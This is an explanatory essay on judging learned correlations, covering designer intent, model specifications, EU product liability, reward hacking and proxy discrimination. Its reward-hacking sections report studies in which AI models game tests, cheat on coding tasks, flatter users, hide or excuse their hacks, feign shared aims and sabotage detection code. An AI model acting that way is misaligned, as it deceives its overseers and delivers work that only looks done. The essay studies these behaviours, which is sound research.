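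Designers may approve of whatever makes their model look good. A company might train the maze agent without deciding between colour and shape, watch it run to the yellow gem, and then announce that it has built a finder of yellow things. The announcement may be sincere, since people often learn what they want by seeing what is available. But the company has changed its description to fit the agent, so in Turner's terms the description functions as a theory. The agent's match with that description is therefore no evidence that the training succeeded.

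Approval of the retinal patterns was better founded, because researchers had tested them on new sets of eyes and would have had reason to reject them if they had all failed. But that support comes from the tests, and a designer's approval adds little to it.

Developers can guard against rationalisation by recording their verdicts before they see what a model does. Lee and colleagues point out that people can label randomly chosen pictures before the heads are trained. This takes more labels, because the heads will agree on many of those pictures. Even when DivDis picks the pictures, the person labelling a cow on sand doesn't need to know which head gave which answer.

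Changing the verdict later can still be reasonable if the facts have changed. For example, someone might accept a detector's reliance on chest drains when no better detector exists, then reject it once a better one is available.

### Whose intention?

In the X-ray example, the designer approved of the scanner cue, but the hospital had reason to object to it. The outpatient with the unsuspected tumour had no intentions about the network, but could be harmed the most by it.

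In *Measuring and Signing Fairness as Performance Under Multiple Stakeholder Distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) propose a way to involve all these people. Each group with an interest in a system collects its own stress tests, which are sets of examples that matter to that group. The system passes a test if it reaches a score fixed in advance. They suggest that anyone who hears a system described as fair should ask which examples support that description and who collected them.

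This makes disagreements visible but doesn't resolve them. In the coloured digits example, one group might supply images in which colour matches the label 90% of the time and require 80% accuracy. Another might supply images in which colour matches the label 10% of the time and require 70%. The colour rule scores 90% and 10%, and the shape rule scores 75% on both, so each rule passes one test and fails the other. Somebody still has to decide which groups may submit tests, how high they can set the pass mark and what happens when no available model passes them all.

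AI companies have begun to state their intentions in advance in public documents. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The companies treat these documents as the authority on correct behaviour, so they can call a behaviour wrong even when the training data favoured it. The Model Spec, for instance, rules out flattering users. A model that learned to agree with users because agreement earned good ratings in training is therefore defective by OpenAI's standard.

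The documents also rank the people whose intentions count. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. People outside the conversation can't give instructions, so their protection depends on rules the company writes for them. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described.

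Neither document can cover every case. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, and where its document is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, taking into account Anthropic's broader intentions. Interpreting the specification therefore depends partly on what its writers would say. That is sensible for cases nobody foresaw, but it makes it harder for outsiders to show that a model has departed from the document.

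### The safety people are entitled to expect

European law gives the maker's intention much less authority. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to explanatory notes in the text prepared for signature, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this means the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what a particular buyer expected.

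Suppose a company sells emergency rooms a detector for collapsed lungs, and the detector misses a patient because it learned to look for chest drains and the patient doesn't have one yet. A court would consider the detector's intended purpose, as well as its instructions, its foreseeable uses and the needs of the people it is for. A warning about patients without drains wouldn't be enough to make an otherwise defective detector safe. The company also couldn't avoid liability by pointing out that nobody meant the network to look for drains, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

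The patient would not have to identify the correlation either. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect once the patient has shown that one is likely, though the company may rebut the presumption. The company can also defend itself by proving that the state of scientific knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence would be difficult to use for chest drains, because researchers have discussed them for years.

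The legal test differs from the one Floridi and colleagues propose because the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective. The legal test also concerns the safety of the whole product, not the merits of any particular feature. A detector could use chest drains without being legally defective if it also reliably found collapsed lungs in patients without drains.

The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, so at the start of that month no court had yet applied it to a trained model. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Member states had until 9 December to change their national laws. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from that day. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had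 still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

The European Commission proposed a separate set of EU liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025 before they became law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

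The 2024 directive allows compensation only for certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination does not trigger liability by itself. A hiring model that rejected women because of a pattern in old records might break other laws, but a rejected applicant would have no claim under the directive unless she had also suffered damage of a kind it covers.

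## When is a high score a hack, and when is it a solution?

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed according to its designers' own reward function. When a behaviour they dislike earns a high score, designers can't use the reward function to show that it is a defect. The learned correlation is then between the behaviour and its reward, and training strengthens it whether or not anyone intended the behaviour. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without delivering what the designers wanted. But the same training also produces unplanned behaviour that people are delighted to have.

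### A boat and a Go move

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers. One concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to maximise its points, assuming a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored about 20% more on average than human players.

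In 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from an early age to make that move only on the third or fourth line, and some wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and strong players now regard the idea as sound.

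Both behaviours surprised the experts, departed from the way skilled people play, obeyed the rules of the game and scored well. The difference is that people wanted AlphaGo to win, but wanted points in CoastRunners only as a sign of progress in the race. If people played CoastRunners for points, as they do pinball, circling the lagoon would be an excellent strategy.

An earlier collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman and colleagues, 2020), includes a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case with a simulated humanoid. Researchers were looking for as many different ways of walking as possible, and removed a rule that ended each trial when the robot's torso dropped too low. They thought the robot couldn't move without using its feet, but it fell over and pushed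 itself along with its hips. This is a good result for someone collecting unusual gaits, but not for someone who needs a robot to walk across a factory.

A controller for an experimental fusion reactor is harder to classify. DeepMind and a Swiss plasma laboratory trained it to hold plasma in place with magnetic coils, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had doubted was possible. But it used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. According to Dharna and colleagues, the physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team not to use it again. The team then successfully retrained the controller without access to those coils. The first controller had done what the reward measured, but the reward didn't account for damage to the reactor, which any engineer would have known to avoid.

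Sometimes the designer's assumption is wrong. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum-optics experiments and assumed that the equipment available to it could entangle photons in at most $3\times3=9$ dimensions. The program returned a design with 10. The design used a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know, and his group later published and extended the idea. In another experiment, researchers evolved an electronic circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The best circuits acted as radio receivers and amplified signals from nearby computers. The amplified signals looked steady over the 2 milliseconds used for scoring.

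Reliability alone can't separate hacks from solutions. Krenn's design should work in any suitably equipped laboratory, and the circuit would presumably fail in a room without computers, but the boat's strategy works every time anyone plays CoastRunners.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which uses a language model to write and improve programs, produced both discoveries and hacks. It made the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. It also wrote programs that interfered with the system grading them. The researchers could tell the discoveries from the hacks because anyone can check whether a set contains three points on a line. Independent checks like this are very useful when people have already settled what counts as success. In the fusion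 reactor, however, the strategy that strained the machine would have passed an independent check of the plasma alone.

Dharna and colleagues divide hacks into those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit a poorly constrained environment, but they call the distinction fuzzy. In one case, agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II left the area where they had control, and the game's built-in program took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed what happened at the edge of that area, so Dharna and colleagues count this as a flaw in the environment. If the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues say they would have counted the same behaviour as a flaw in the reward.

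### Two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

A mathematical definition might seem to avoid these difficulties. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions on a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under each function, usually with later rewards counting for less. The two functions are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

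$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if there is no pair of policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

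| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, this reversal can't happen. Any policy that scores higher on the proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms than the other policy, which can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen.

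This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards again rank the policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set, which leaves room to adjust a policy's action probabilities slightly in every direction. If two reward functions are unhackable with respect to each other on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same value, then they rank all its policies in the same order. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that come close to the best possible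 proxy score. A useful proxy is therefore unhackable on these sets only if it ranks their policies exactly as the true reward does.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore favours one direction in the space of visit counts. Unless two functions favour the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other, and an open set has room for that change.

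Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function there is a non-trivial, non-equivalent one that is unhackable with it, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts don't all lie on a single line. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so along a line it can only rise, fall or stay constant. Two non-trivial rewards therefore rank the policies either in the same order, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite orders, which makes them hackable.

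Hackability is a very demanding standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reversal may involve two policies that no training run would ever reach, so it doesn't mean that hacking will occur. The definition is also symmetric, so swapping the two reward functions changes nothing, and a person has to say which one is the true one. In CoastRunners, circling ranks above finishing by points and below it by race position. If someone wanted points and trained the agent on race position instead, finishing the race would be the hack.

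A related problem can arise when agents train inside a learned simulation. In one simulation of the game Doom, an agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting, which doesn't work in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines such cases by keeping the reward fixed and comparing the simulation with reality. A simulation is exploitable if one policy beats another in the simulation but loses to it in reality, and the paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Researchers can find out which policy does better in reality by running both, but no such experiment can reveal which of two reward functions is the true one.

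### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that Skalse and colleagues ask too much of a proxy. Designers choose a proxy because it seems to follow what they want under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues represent ordinary behaviour by a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and require the proxy to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy ends up worse than the base policy by the true reward:

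$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R).$$

In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulation had to reduce everyone's travel time. The proxy was average speed, which correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally. Cars optimised for this proxy blocked the ramps onto the motorway. This raised the average speed because traffic already on the motorway moved faster, while drivers on the ramps remained stuck.

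The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise policies for straying from ordinary behaviour. If $\tilde R$ is the proxy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

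Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's states and actions depart from those of the base policy. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward must have improved by at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$ standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is $-0.25$, so the true reward may have fallen.

The table shows the true reward policies earned in four of the tests, where higher is better. The traffic and blood-glucose figures are in thousands.

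| Test | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not trained |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four. These results use the penalty strength that worked best, and finding that strength requires the true reward. The penalty also applies to any unusual behaviour, good or bad. If ordinary human play had been the base policy for Go, the penalty would have discouraged Move 37 for the same reason it discouraged blocking the ramps.

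Both definitions take the true reward as given. In the traffic test, Laidlaw and colleagues used total travel time as the true reward, but a city might also care about noise or pedestrians, and a policy that counted as a solution by travel time might then count as a hack. The chatbot test shows the problem more clearly. Its proxy was a small model trained to predict human preferences, and its "true" reward was a larger one. The chatbot row is missing an entry because the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the larger model, having found that a chatbot could hack that one too with enough optimisation. They could only have recognised this by comparing the larger model's scores with some further idea of a good answer.

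### Requests that leave things out

The same gap exists whenever someone gives an AI agent a task. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out that a request rarely specifies everything the user wants, so the easiest plan that satisfies its wording may be one the user would have refused. Someone who asks an agent to "make the tests pass" usually wants the software to work, and uses the tests to check that it does. They don't say so because a human colleague would assume it.

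*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters a programming task's tests so that they contradict its written description. A program that passes must therefore violate the description, so the pass rate directly measures cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models cheated on up to 76% of the more realistic tasks.

This measure is unusually clean, but it depends on a rule that the description outranks the tests. In ordinary software work, the description is sometimes out of date and the tests reflect what the customer now wants. A programmer who noticed the conflict could reasonably follow either, as long as they told someone. The benchmark's cases look like cheating because the model satisfies the tests as if the conflict did not exist.

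It can be hard to recognise a hack from actions alone. Belenky and colleagues trained a small detector on records of agents working at a computer terminal. With the agents' written reasoning included, it distinguished hacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.947. A version trained and tested on only the task, the commands and their output reached 0.763, and the hacks it missed consisted mostly of ordinary file browsing. A large language model acting as judge reached 0.917 without the reasoning, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% it caught 44% of hacks, compared with 62% with the reasoning. Another model had rewritten the reasoning in the hacking records to remove explicit references to hacking, so traces of that rewriting may explain part of the difference.

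### Long answers and agreeable ones

Chatbots learn from a proxy based on human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to score well with that model. Any feature of an answer that correlates with approval can then earn reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an early language model that OpenAI trained to write text with positive sentiment, which learned to steer every story towards a wedding party.

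Length is a less obvious example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that training a model on a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training it with a reward model. A longer answer may be better because it covers an exception or explains a step, or it may just look thorough to a rater in a hurry. The correlation between length and approval is the same in both cases, and a developer who removed it completely would penalise answers that needed to be long.

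Agreement with the user also predicts approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. This preference is often reasonable, since users are often right. Suppose they are right about 80% of the questions on which they state a view. A chatbot that always agrees will then be right 80% of the time, and will beat one that answers independently and is right 75% of the time. But its answers add nothing to what users already believe. Like the detector that looks for chest drains, it does best where someone already knows the answer, and it fails on the 20% of questions where users needed help.

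OpenAI had to make this judgement in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed poor decisions and encouraged negative emotions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on standard evaluations, and users in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

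The update was an improvement if measured by immediate approval. OpenAI withdrew it because the company cared about something it had no reliable score for, such as whether the advice was good for people. Calling the behaviour a hack means ranking what users would want on reflection above what they like at the time. Most people would accept that ranking for advice about medication, though some might reject it for a chatbot meant only to cheer them up.

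Asking people to look more carefully doesn't fully solve the problem. Dharna and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. The designers fixed that case by adding visual cues to help people judge depth. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites a language-model study in which training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing without making answers more correct.

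### Telling a model that it may cheat

So far, "hack" has been a label people apply to behaviour after the fact. Experiments with language models suggest that applying it during training can change what a model learns.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where those methods worked, taken from the real training of Anthropic's Claude models. The model learned to use the methods and began to misbehave in unrelated settings. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about different ones. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

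The researchers then repeated the training with the same tasks and rewards, but added a short statement to the instructions that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. They think models learn from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too. In their view, training a model to do something it has learned to treat as forbidden therefore strengthens a broader tendency to behave badly, and giving permission stops the model from associating the hack with other bad behaviour.

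This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it in *Inoculation Prompting* when training models to imitate flawed examples. They added a request for the flaw to the training prompts and left it out when they tested the models. If the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to make the model behave that way when nobody asks.

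Khalifa and colleagues have since tested parts of this in openly available models. They built a task in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also pass by altering the puzzle or the program that checks the answer. The proxy reward is for passing that program's check. The true reward is for correctly solving the original puzzle, and it is easy to compute. When they trained eight models directly, only two learned to cheat. They then trained the others to imitate 15,599 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. These solutions had been kept because they passed the check, but about 1.2% were cheats. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of puzzles by the end of reinforcement learning.

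They tried several remedies on this model, all of which brought cheating below 20%.

| Remedy | Effect on honest performance |
|---|---|
| Forbid cheating, strict wording | Fell to zero |
| Forbid cheating, milder wording | Settled near 40% |
| Ask for cheating in training, then remove the request | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalise detected cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Remove the cheats from the examples beforehand | Reached about 78%, the best result |

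Asking for the cheat during training almost eliminated it when the request was removed, which supports the basic idea of inoculation. But the model spent part of its training learning to cheat instead of learning arithmetic, and the two methods in the bottom rows worked better. Both methods require a way to recognise cheating. Comparing the files before and after is enough in this task, but few real tasks are so simple.

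Hu and colleagues at Meta followed the set-up of MacDiarmid and colleagues more closely. They trained four open models on programming problems, with instructions that described three ways of defeating the tests and ranged from requesting these methods to prohibiting them. All four models learned to hack. Prohibition delayed the hacking and made it less common but didn't prevent it, and models told not to hack often hid what they were doing or presented it as legitimate. One model still classified the methods as hacks when asked about them, but described its own use of them as a way of preventing hacking.

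These results fit the view that a model learns something different from a forbidden act than from a permitted one. They are not full replications, because both teams measured cheating and how models described it but did not measure the wider misbehaviour that permission reduced in Anthropic's experiments. The evidence for that wider effect comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

### What permission can settle

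Even if permission changes what a model learns, we can't decide whether a high score is a hack by asking whether anyone allowed the method. That test doesn't fit the earlier cases, where nobody had forbidden the fusion controller to use the extra coils or specifically approved Move 37. Permission also doesn't make a bad result good, since a model that cheats with its developers' approval still produces a program that doesn't work.

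Permission matters when judging whether the model did anything wrong in producing the result. A security tester who breaks into a bank at the bank's request has done nothing wrong, but the bank still needs to fix the weakness the tester found. A model can also tamper with a test and still produce a correct solution. Hu and colleagues don't count this as a confirmed hack, because they require that the submission contain a known method of defeating the tests, pass the ordinary tests and fail a stricter check. That definition is sensible for measuring how often cheating produces a false pass, but an employer who discovered the tampering would still have reason to trust the model less.

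It also matters who gives permission. Developers can let a model exploit a training exercise because they set the exercise and know not to rely on the score. If a contractor tells an agent to get a building's fire-safety software past its tests by any available means, the agent has the contractor's permission but not that of the people who will work in the building.

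## When may a model use a feature that correlates with race or sex?

People affected by a model may object to it even when its predictions are accurate and its developers approve of how it makes them. For example, women tend to drive more safely than men and make fewer car insurance claims, so an insurer that knows a customer's sex can set a more accurate price. Many European insurers once did this, but in *Test-Achats* (2011) the European Court of Justice ruled that the practice was incompatible with equal treatment. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that the court ruled this way even though sex helps to predict claims.

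Such cases are the hardest for any standard based purely on prediction. The correlation between sex and claims is real, people recognise it easily, and it could hold in every country where the insurer does business. If using it is wrong, that must be because it harms the people it disadvantages or treats them unfairly. Race and sex are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts their use in decisions.

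### A comment containing the word "gay"

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to detect toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to make people leave a discussion. The network learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or not. Early versions gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

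The network had learned a real pattern. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports that 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" in this collection were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. The word is good evidence of toxicity for a program that understands little of the rest of the sentence. But the pattern exists because so many people use the word in abuse, and the resulting mistakes affect people who use it to describe themselves.

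Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that each affected word was no more common in toxic examples than in the rest. They tested the network on artificial sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. Differences between groups in false alarm rates fell by 29%, while the AUC on real comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help.

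Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the existing examples instead. They imagined an ideal world in which mentioning a group says nothing about whether a comment is toxic, and treated the real data as a distorted sample from it. If $z$ is the group mentioned and $y$ is the label, each example gets the weight

$$w=\frac{Q(y)}{P(y\mid z)},$$

where $Q(y)$ is how common the label is in the ideal world and $P(y\mid z)$ is how common it is in the real data for comments that mention the group. If 9.6% of comments are toxic in the ideal world too, a harmless comment containing "gay" counts $0.904/0.426\approx2.1$ times and a toxic one $0.096/0.574\approx0.17$ times. No data could confirm this ideal world, since Zhang and colleagues chose it to represent how things should be.

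The harm from the correlation depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe a site that automatically deletes high-scoring comments, which makes it harder to discuss being gay. Another site might have moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, so comments containing "gay" would appear sooner and others later. If the site published all the checked comments together, the bias might affect nobody. Dixon and colleagues therefore separate a model's unintended bias from the unfairness of a particular use. They still try to remove the bias, because a developer can't foresee every use.

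### Why deleting the attribute fails

Weerts and colleagues explain why removing race and sex from the data is not enough to avoid discrimination. If the outcome is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that association, using other features that carry the same information. For example, a postcode can reveal ethnicity in a segregated city. Toxicity detectors also tend to flag inoffensive greetings in African American English, even though the greetings contain no identity word to delete.

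*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a hypothetical bank that predicts loan defaults from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced.

Other features correlate with a protected attribute but predict the outcome for a different reason. Weerts and colleagues contrast two cases, using a distinction drawn by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz:

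- *part-time work ← sex → careful driving → insurance claims*
- *vocabulary ← education → job qualifications*

In the first case, part-time work helps predict claims because it indicates the driver's sex. In the second, an applicant's vocabulary indicates their education. If education also makes people less likely to be religious, a hiring model that favours a wide vocabulary will disadvantage religious applicants, but not because it infers their religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call only the first case proxy discrimination, though the distinction may not console a religious applicant who loses the job.

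### Admissions at Berkeley

A dispute about university admissions shows why the path between an attribute and a decision matters. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, but the rates within individual departments were about the same (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*).

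Two imaginary departments are enough to produce these figures. Suppose one admits 60% of applicants and the other 20%, whatever their sex. If 60% of men but only 35% of women apply to the first, the overall rates are

$$0.60\times60\%+0.40\times20\%=44\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.35\times60\%+0.65\times20\%=34\%.$$

Equal overall rates can also hide unequal treatment. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that dismisses 5.8% of teachers given weak classes and 5.8% of those given strong ones. In rich neighbourhoods, however, it dismisses 25% of teachers with weak classes and about 7% of those with strong ones. The overall rates match only because few teachers in rich neighbourhoods have weak classes.

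*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the Berkeley case to introduce resolving variables, which the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. If choice of department is a resolving variable, sex is allowed to affect admission through that choice. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

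A proxy variable is also influenced by the protected attribute, but people judge that it should not affect the decision. An applicant's name is a typical example. A predictor $R$ is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy $P$ to any value leaves the distribution of its predictions the same:

$$\mathbb{P}(R\mid do(P=p))=\mathbb{P}(R\mid do(P=p'))\quad\text{for all } p,p'.$$

Under the first idea, any influence of sex on the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while under the second, any influence is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

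### One graph, two labels

A small model of college admissions shows how much the label matters. Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, $M$ the number of advanced mathematics courses an applicant has taken, and $X$ the applicant's score on an entrance test. Both $M$ and $X$ are measured relative to the average woman. Suppose that

$$M=2A+N_M,\qquad X=A+3M+N_X,$$

where $N_M$ and $N_X$ are individual differences that average zero and don't depend on sex. The average man has taken two more courses, and each course adds 3 points to the test score. Men also score 1 point higher for some other reason, such as the way the questions are written. The average man therefore scores 7 points more. The college ranks applicants by

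$$R=\lambda_M M+\lambda_X X$$

and has to choose the two weights.

Suppose first that the college labels mathematics courses a proxy, perhaps because schools steer girls away from them. If someone sets $M$ to a value $m$, the ranking score becomes

$$R=(\lambda_M+3\lambda_X)\,m+\lambda_X(A+N_X).$$

This doesn't depend on $m$ only if $\lambda_M=-3\lambda_X$. With $\lambda_X=1$, the college must use $X-3M$, which removes the points that the courses added.

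Now suppose the college labels the courses resolving, because students choose them and they prepare people for a degree. Sex is then allowed to affect the ranking through courses, but not through the extra point on the test. A model that isn't given an applicant's sex can't separate that point from the rest of the score, so it has to ignore the test ($\lambda_X=0$) and rank applicants by courses alone. If the model is given their sex, it can use the test score and subtract the point for men, for example by ranking applicants by $X-A$.

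| Label for mathematics courses | Example of a ranking score | Average man's lead | Woman with 2 courses and a test score of 6 | Man with 0 courses and a test score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | $X$ | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Proxy | $X-3M$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Resolving | $X-A$ | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Relabelling one variable changes which part of the gap the college must remove and reverses the order of the two applicants in the table's last columns. Relabelling doesn't always help the group with the lower average, since the woman in the table loses her place when the courses count as a proxy.

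The graph, the equations and the applicants are the same under both labels. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a proxy as just an effect of the protected attribute "that we choose to label as a proxy". They also prove that, even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, statistics alone generally can't show whether the best predictor has unresolved discrimination, because two causal graphs can produce exactly the same data with unresolved discrimination in only one of them. An analyst therefore needs both a causal graph and a reason for each label.

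### Reasons for choosing a label

The most obvious reason to accept a feature is that it is relevant to merit or risk. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) suggests asking whether a feature would belong in a true model of how the outcome comes about. A postcode belongs in a model of flood damage because it indicates how low the land lies and whether it has flooded before. Even if its correlation with race is the same, it doesn't belong in a model of which students deserve a university place, where it probably stands in for race or wealth.

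But relevance can't be the whole answer, because sex is relevant to car insurance. People may also dispute what counts as merit. A university that wants students who have overcome hardship could treat a poor postcode as evidence in an applicant's favour.

A second reason is that many people think it fairer to judge applicants by their choices than by circumstances they couldn't avoid. This would explain why it seems unfair for a court to consider whether a defendant's parents were ever arrested. However, nobody chooses their age, and few people object when a doctor considers it. Choices also depend on circumstances. For example, a girl can't choose to take advanced mathematics if her school doesn't offer it.

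Past injustice can be a reason to reject a feature, or to distrust the labels that make it predictive. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its earlier decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because its labels apparently recorded the earlier selectors' prejudice. A bank faces a harder case when past discrimination has left some applicants with lower incomes, because income still affects whether they can repay. Ignoring income could leave them with debts they can't afford, but relying on it could keep them poor.

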